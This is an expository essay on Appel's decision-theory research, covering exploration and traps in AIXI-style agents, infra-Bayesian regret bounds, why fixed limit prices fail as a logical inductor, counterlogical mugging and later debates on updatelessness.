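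Exploration steps also make the decision rule inconsistent, because the agent maximises expected utility except when an exploration step requires otherwise. Appel expected any agent with such a rule to delete it as the agent matured. Another reader was not convinced, because an agent that understood what exploration was for might keep it. The reader compared exploration to the chicken rule, which a consistent agent never has to carry out but which lets it reason about actions it won't take. An agent could see that deleting the rule would destroy this ability. The reader added that the comparison might fail, because Löb's theorem does not hold when "provable" is replaced with "at least 95% probable".

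The 2025 theorems of Demski and colleagues don't settle this, because the theorems concern agents that always maximise expected utility. The reply seems right about the chicken rule, since a consistent agent loses nothing by following it. It is weaker for random exploration, because the agent loses something every time it explores. If the agent understands what an experiment would teach it, it can choose when to run the experiment and doesn't need a rule that forces it to.

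Appel proposed instead that an agent should explore when it believes that the action isn't a trap and that what it learns will be worth more than the immediate loss. His model was AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected total reward. AIXI has no separate exploration rule, and by its own probabilities it would do worse with one. Demski reached a similar view in 2021. He pointed out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world, and he hoped for a theorem showing that an agent without forced exploration tries everything except what it considers too risky.

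AIXI can also be too cautious, as Appel admitted. If its starting beliefs give enough weight to a world that sends it to hell for departing from a fixed list of actions, it will follow the list forever and never find out that the threat was empty. Exploration steps would fix this, but Appel preferred delegation, as in Kosoy's work on an agent that hands the choice to a human when it suspects a trap. The human's choices help the agent tell real traps from imaginary ones, and in time it can learn to do better than the human.

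Later, he expected the agent to find most traps without springing them. Small nuclear tests in empty places show what a full arsenal would do, and if a huge particle accelerator could destroy the vacuum of space, experiments at lower energies should give some warning. A hypothesis that one particular action causes disaster, with no warning signs, needs an extra law of physics just for that action, so an agent that favours simpler hypotheses will give it little weight.

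A third reader thought this too optimistic. The agent's starting beliefs may include simple hypotheses that predict well until a critical moment and then make predictions that manipulate the agent, and no earlier evidence would expose them. The reader saw this as a reason for delegation, because the agent can hand over the choice at that moment. Some traps may also have no safe test. For example, a controlled collapse of the vacuum might be the only way to escape the heat death of the universe, but the experiments needed to learn how to do it might set off an uncontrolled one.

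The same reader also questioned the idea of a trap. Suppose that action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, and that B gives even odds. A is the better choice, and there is no trap. We can also divide the same uncertainty into possible worlds in which the result of each action is fixed. In some of them A leads to hell and B to heaven, so an agent that picks A learns too late that it was a trap, even though the overall odds are the same. The reader concluded that nobody can build an agent that is almost certain to avoid every trap, but that we can aim for one that chooses as well as possible given our beliefs.

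This supports Appel's preference for AIXI over exploration steps. However, the reader pointed out that an agent can carry out a form of Thompson sampling in polynomial time when there are finitely many hypotheses, each a simple enough environment. Finding the best plan under all the hypotheses together, as AIXI does, probably takes longer.

### Putting a price on learning

Seven years later, Appel returned to the trade-off between earning reward and learning in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). On each of *T* rounds, the agent in this paper picks an action, sees an observation and gets a reward between 0 and 1. Each of its hypotheses, or models, assigns to every action a set of probability distributions over observations. The environment may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. A household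 robot, for example, might have precise probabilities for how objects move but only a range of possibilities for what people do.

Under each model, an agent that picks the best action is guaranteed some average reward, even in the worst environment the model allows. The agent's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the total guaranteed under the true model. If the guarantee is 0.7 per round and the agent averages 0.65 over 1,000 rounds, its regret is 50.

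Appel and Kosoy account for what an agent loses while learning with the decision-estimation coefficient, which they adapted from earlier work on models with a single distribution for each action. Suppose the agent estimates that A gives a reward of 0.6 and B gives 0.5, but under a rival model B gives 0.9. If the agent never tries B, it will never get evidence against the rival model, and it might be losing 0.3 every round. Each trial of B loses 0.1 by the agent's current estimate but helps to show which model is right. The agent therefore looks for probabilities for its actions such that any model under which its regret would be large also predicts noticeably different observations. The coefficient, dec(ε), measures how much regret per round is still possible under the best such probabilities, if models can differ from the estimate by only about ε on average. The cutoff is gradual, so a model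 at twice the allowed squared distance can still count at half weight.

The main theorem bounds the regret of an algorithm that chooses its odds in this way:

regret ≤ 2*T* · dec(ε) + α + 2*T*δ, where ε = √(β/*T*)

Here β limits the total error of the agent's predictions, and α limits how much they overestimate its rewards. Both limits hold except with probability δ. The predictions come from a betting market in which each model has a bettor. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can therefore keep winning forever, and the predictions have to approach what the true model allows. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market predicts too much reward. This bettor is needed because a model may guarantee only a reward of "at least 0.7", and a market that kept predicting 0.9 when the real reward was 0.8 would not contradict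 the model. The announcement *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision Estimation Theory* (2025) notes that this way of forming beliefs closely resembles logical induction.

With 1,000 models and δ = 0.001, β is only about 14.5. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, total regret grows roughly as √*T*, so over a hundred times as many rounds, total regret is about ten times as large and the average per round is about a tenth as large. In one setting, where the agent repeats an episode with a fixed number of steps, the best earlier bound grew as *T*^(2/3). For a million episodes, the new bound reduces the part that depends on *T* from 10,000 to 1,000. Appel and Kosoy also improved the bound from Kosoy's *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*. The old bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the models, while the new one grows in proportion to that number. They did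 not try to make the algorithm fast enough to be practical.

The algorithm still picks its actions at random, but it has no separate exploration step, because a single calculation sets the probabilities to serve both reward and learning. It doesn't deal with traps. A model counts as true only if its guarantee holds after every possible history, including those in which the agent has made a terrible mistake. If some action would permanently reduce all rewards to zero, every true model has to allow for zero reward from then on, so none can guarantee more than zero. An agent that takes this action on the first round therefore has no regret.

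## Two arguments from the limit of a logical inductor

In spring 2018 Appel wrote two posts about the probabilities that a logical inductor would approach if it ran forever. A logical inductor is a market in mathematical sentences that no efficient trader can exploit. The first post, published by mid-April, proves that these limiting probabilities would not themselves qualify as a logical inductor. The second, from 3 May, uses them to question whether an agent should be updateless, meaning that it chooses as it would have wanted to before it learned the facts.

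### Why a market with fixed prices fails

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that prices in a logical inductor converge. If a price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, earning at least 0.2 per share each time. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the limiting prices predict a sequence of bits as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that no market with fixed prices is a logical inductor, even if its prices are fixed at these limits.

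The proof needs sentences that the theorem prover will never prove or disprove. Suppose they describe the first bits of an infinite string. Level 1 has two sentences, "the string starts with 0" and "the string starts with 1". Level 2 has four, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and level *m* has 2ᵐ. Exactly one sentence on each level is true, so the prices on a level must add up to 1, or a trader could profit. The lowest price on level *m* is therefore at most 2⁻ᵐ.

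Appel's trader goes through this tree one sentence a day, each day selling what it bought the day before and spending one dollar on the next sentence. Because prices never move, it always gets its dollar back, so it can never lose more than a dollar. Level 10 has 1,024 sentences, and a dollar buys at least 1,024 shares of the cheapest, which are worth at least $1,024 if that sentence is true. The trader doesn't need to identify that sentence in advance, because it reaches every sentence on the level within 2,046 days. On level 20 the possible gain is over a million dollars. The prover never rules these gains out, and they have no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

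The gains can even occur in a single possible world. If one always follows the cheaper branch down from the top of the tree, the price at least halves at every step. In the world where that whole path is true, the trader's wealth reaches a new peak on every level. But the trader never collects this money, because the prover never settles a sentence in the tree. A real logical inductor can also counter the trader by moving its prices overnight, so that the trader no longer gets its dollar back.

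Appel concluded that the definition of a logical inductor was probably too strict. "Sam", probably Eisenstat again, had pointed out that it makes two demands. Prices must not allow a sure profit, and they must not be far too low for anything that might be true. The final probabilities fail only the second. The post suggests two ways to weaken the meaning of "exploit":

1. The worlds in which the trader gets rich must have positive total probability under some suitable measure. The path of cheapest branches is one world among infinitely many and would normally have probability zero.
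2. The trader's wealth must go to infinity, and not merely reach higher and higher peaks. Even in its lucky world, Appel's trader is down a dollar on most days.

In support of the first, Appel noted that no program can print the path of lowest-priced branches. If one could, the prices along the path would stay above some fixed positive number, by a theorem in *Logical Induction*. He thought it might be unreasonable to demand protection in a world that nobody can describe.

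A commenter found a mistake in the version of the tree for ordinary arithmetic. Appel had built it from statements that successive axiom systems are consistent, but some of these statements imply others, so some branches contradict themselves. The commenter repaired this with self-referential sentences and argued that the second weakening doesn't help. A new trader buys φ₁, then "φ₁ and φ₂", then "φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃", and so on, spending 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the *n*-th purchase. It chooses the sentences so that the *n*-th combination costs at most 2⁻ⁿ, so each purchase brings at least one share. If a combination turns out to be too expensive, the trader sells it and everything built on it at cost and picks a different sentence. It never spends more than a dollar in total. If all its sentences are true, its wealth grows by at least a dollar with every purchase and never falls back. The commenter only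 sketched this proof but expected the rest to be routine. The argument doesn't rule out the first weakening, at least if the market's own prices serve as the measure, because the combinations' prices shrink to zero.

In a later discussion on LessWrong, a researcher described unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, on a weaker definition that fixed prices can satisfy. As the researcher remembered the theorem, any algorithm that satisfies the weaker definition for every possible theorem prover also satisfies the original one. Fixed prices satisfy the weaker definition only because they are tailored to one prover's output. If the theorem is right, the original definition excludes no practically useful algorithm that the weaker one allows, since a useful algorithm has to learn from whatever prover it gets.

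On 9 August 2026, a commenter on a LessWrong post about probabilities for agents that lose their memory gave this result as the reason they had abandoned logical induction. The commenter also wondered whether it was a good habit to drop a whole line of thought over one deep problem. Abandoning logical induction over this result seems hasty, because no program can compute the final prices, so no agent will ever have to rely on them.

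### Mugging on a digit of π

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which Appel described as mostly a write-up of a discussion with Abram Demski, begins with counterfactual mugging. A near-perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it comes up 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it comes up 1, Omega gives the agent $2, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on 0. A policy of paying earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 on average, and refusing earns nothing. But once the coin has come up 0, paying loses a dollar. CDT and EDT agents would commit to paying if they could do so before the flip, but they refuse afterwards, while an updateless agent pays.

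A variant that Appel calls counterlogical mugging replaces the coin with a distant binary digit of a constant such as π. If the digit is 1, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done in the mathematically impossible case where the digit is 0.

Appel considered an agent that uses the limit of a universal inductor. *Universal Inductors* defines a universal inductor as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings that meets the standard for a logical inductor without being given any theorems. If each bit stands for a sentence, conditioning the same universal inductor on the theorems of any consistent theory gives a logical inductor for that theory. The universal inductor seemed a natural starting point for an agent that has to choose as if it knew no mathematics.

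In Appel's example, the agent sees the opening digits of π, and Omega then asks about a digit much further along. The limit gives the full string of π's digits a positive probability, so after a long enough opening the agent is nearly certain of the distant digit. If the digit is 0, the agent knows that paying would cost it $1, and refuses. If the digit is 1, the agent is almost sure that Omega will never ask for money, so a policy of paying costs almost nothing. The agent adopts that policy, and Omega predicts that it would have paid and gives it $2.

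An earlier post, *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, had treated the same fact as a defect. The post sought an agent that could be unsure about a digit of π and reason about both possibilities. But a powerful universal inductor's probabilities already favor the correct digits before it learns which axioms it is working with. A string that matches π for a long time and then differs from it gets a low probability because it needs a longer description.

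To the objection that if the digit had been different, the agent's calculation of it would have been different too, Appel replied that no clean version of that situation exists. The inductor's traders include every efficient method of calculation: well-known algorithms, algorithms not yet invented, random sampling, calculations on encrypted data, and programs that check themselves and report any tampering. Some traders could even encode the digits in the price of an obscure sentence for others to read. To fool them all, Omega would have to change everything connected with the digit, then everything connected with that, and eventually all of mathematics.

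Omega could instead alter only the calculations it can recognise. Suppose the true digit is 1 and inductors A and B both know this, but most of A's traders compute it in ways Omega can't detect. When Omega simulates A in a world where the digit is 0, A still believes it is 1, sticks to its policy and pays. B believes the altered digit and refuses. A gets the money and B doesn't, only because they calculate differently. Appel concluded that the problem is unfair because it rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does. He compared it to judging someone by what they would do if they believed the moon was about to crash into the Earth.

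Readers raised two objections. The first was that a logical inductor can't predict the digit if it is too distant to compute efficiently, and the problem was meant to be about questions the agent can't answer in advance. Appel had avoided this by using the limit, which no real agent reaches, so his argument covers only agents that already know the answer.

The second reader removed the need for an impossible world. Suppose that at first nobody can tell whether some digit is odd or even, and that later everybody can. At the start, Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. If the digit turns out to be even, Omega gives the agent $10 with that probability. If odd and even are equally likely at the start, an agent that is sure to pay expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50. The best policy is still to pay, but Appel's reason for calling the problem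 unfair doesn't apply, because Omega only forecasts a choice that may really happen and doesn't tamper with anybody's calculations.

### When it pays to look first

Appel's doubts were only about the updateless choices that *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post from which he took some of his terms, calls "mixed-upside". In these cases, only another possible version of the agent benefits. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent that pays gets nothing back, and whether the deal was good depends on the odds it started with. The post calls cases in which the agent itself benefits "all-upside". An example is a Newcomb's problem in which the agent can calculate what the predictor has predicted. Like the updateless agent in the transparent version, it does best to take one box regardless of what it knows.

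The main argument for paying anyway is stability. One commenter on that post argued that an agent that expects a mugging tomorrow and can rewrite itself today will make itself pay, by ordinary expected utility reasoning. An AI would soon discard any theory on which it should refuse. The person who replied accepted this but warned that full updatelessness might be impossible to combine with logical induction. If the mugging depends on whether a large number is prime, the agent must ignore enough mathematics to be unsure of the answer, but not so much that it no longer understands the offer. Nobody knows how many rules of thumb about primes it should keep. The agent could think for a short fixed time, choose a policy and stick to it, but a logical inductor's unreliable early beliefs could make that policy terrible.

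Appel replied to the stability argument with an example in which the earlier self wants the later self to learn something before deciding. Omega will run a counterfactual mugging on a bit, with the same amounts of $1 and $2, and the agent may first look at an auxiliary bit that matches Omega's bit 75% of the time. If the auxiliary bit is fair, the possibilities are as follows.

| Auxiliary bit | Average result of paying | Average result of refusing |
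|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25 | $0 |
| 0 | 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25 | $0 |

An agent that always pays earns $0.50 on average. An agent that looks at the auxiliary bit and pays only if it is 1 earns half of $1.25, or $0.625.

The advantage depends on Omega keeping the auxiliary bit at its actual value when it predicts what the agent would have done if the main bit were 0. If Omega sets the auxiliary bit to 0 as well, it will always predict that the agent who looks would refuse to pay, and will never give that agent any money. The agent will still pay when the auxiliary bit is 1 and the main bit is 0, so it loses $0.125 on average and would do better to choose its policy without looking.

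The general argument is a familiar one about the value of information. Let *x* be what the agent can learn, and let *r*(π, *x*) be the average reward of policy π when *x* is true. Then

*E*[max over π of *r*(π, *x*)] ≥ max over π of *E*[*r*(π, *x*)]

On the left the agent picks the best policy for each *x*, and on the right it must pick one policy for all of them. So an agent should learn everything that Omega will hold fixed, and only then choose a policy for the rest. Appel noted that the proof uses ordinary probabilities and doesn't quite carry over to logical inductors. The proof also doesn't show how the agent can find out what Omega will hold fixed, and in the second reader's example the agent should ignore the digit even after it has become easy to compute.

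### The debate since 2024

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that there is no general rule for what an agent should ignore. He used the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to be aggressive or give way, and both do very badly if both are aggressive. A player who waits to see what the other does, and gives way to aggression, invites aggression. Even thinking about the other player's likely move can weaken a player's position in the same way. Each player is therefore tempted to commit to aggression before thinking further, and if both do, they get the conflict neither wanted. An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

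Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so news can't hurt it unless another agent accepts a loss in order to punish it for knowing. Soto agreed, and said that his descriptions of agents "scared" to learn were partly a caricature. His concern was that an agent must decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which facts, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently. Two updateless agents can therefore each do what looks best from the start and still end up in conflict. Soto's reply seems right, at least on this point, because Yudkowsky's objection concerns one agent's consistency over time and doesn't show that two such agents will coordinate.

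Another reader proposed that agents should use what they calculate but stay updateless about what they observe. Thinking clearly would then never be a disadvantage. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and thought that some agents would still try to gain by committing before they had done the calculations. The reader was willing to accept some losses because muggings over mathematical facts must be rare. This rule is simpler than Appel's, under which an agent uses whatever the predictor holds fixed, whether the agent calculated or observed it. But an agent following the simpler rule gives up the $4.50 in the example where Omega makes its forecast before anybody knows the digit.

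By then Appel, writing as Diffractor (2024), was trying to make updateless choice practical. *UDT1.01* was the first of ten planned posts, with an algorithm to come in the eighth, and he had published five by December 2025. It explains why an agent can't just choose the best policy at the start. With two possible observations, two actions and ten turns, there are about a thousand situations to plan for, and so more than 10³⁰⁰ policies. No shortcut works in every environment, because an environment could reward exactly one policy and punish all the others. Appel therefore looked for a narrower class of environments in which an agent could learn to do well.

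*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (2024) keeps one of his conclusions from 2018, that there is no fact about what an agent would believe if the digits of π were different. The agent should not try to consult such a version of itself. It should judge effects on possibilities it has since ruled out using the beliefs of its most recent past self that did not yet know how things would turn out. It may still break a past self's promise if far more turns out to be at stake than that self expected.

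The post also extends the argument for looking first so that it covers logical inductors. In the long run, they expect better results from thinking longer before they choose, provided that the value of committing to an action now is no higher than the value they expect to assign to that action later. Appel called this assumption "dubious". It fails against an opponent that can see a commitment made now but is too simple to predict a later choice, because waiting loses the advantage of committing first.

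The 2025 tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues don't address this question, because the agents in them judge every option by their starting probabilities. The LessWrong discussion of August 2026 raised a different difficulty, using a 2008 example credited to Wichardt. Two copies of Alice must each pick one of two coffee shops without communicating, and Alice gains 5 if they meet. Bob wants the opposite of what Alice wants, and she loses 1 if he turns up where they meet. Judged from the start, Alice's best policy is to send both copies to the same shop. Bob's best reply is to go there too, but then Alice would do better to switch shops, and Bob would do better to follow her. No two policies are best replies to each other, so Alice and Bob can't both be updateless in the usual sense and both be right about what the other will do.
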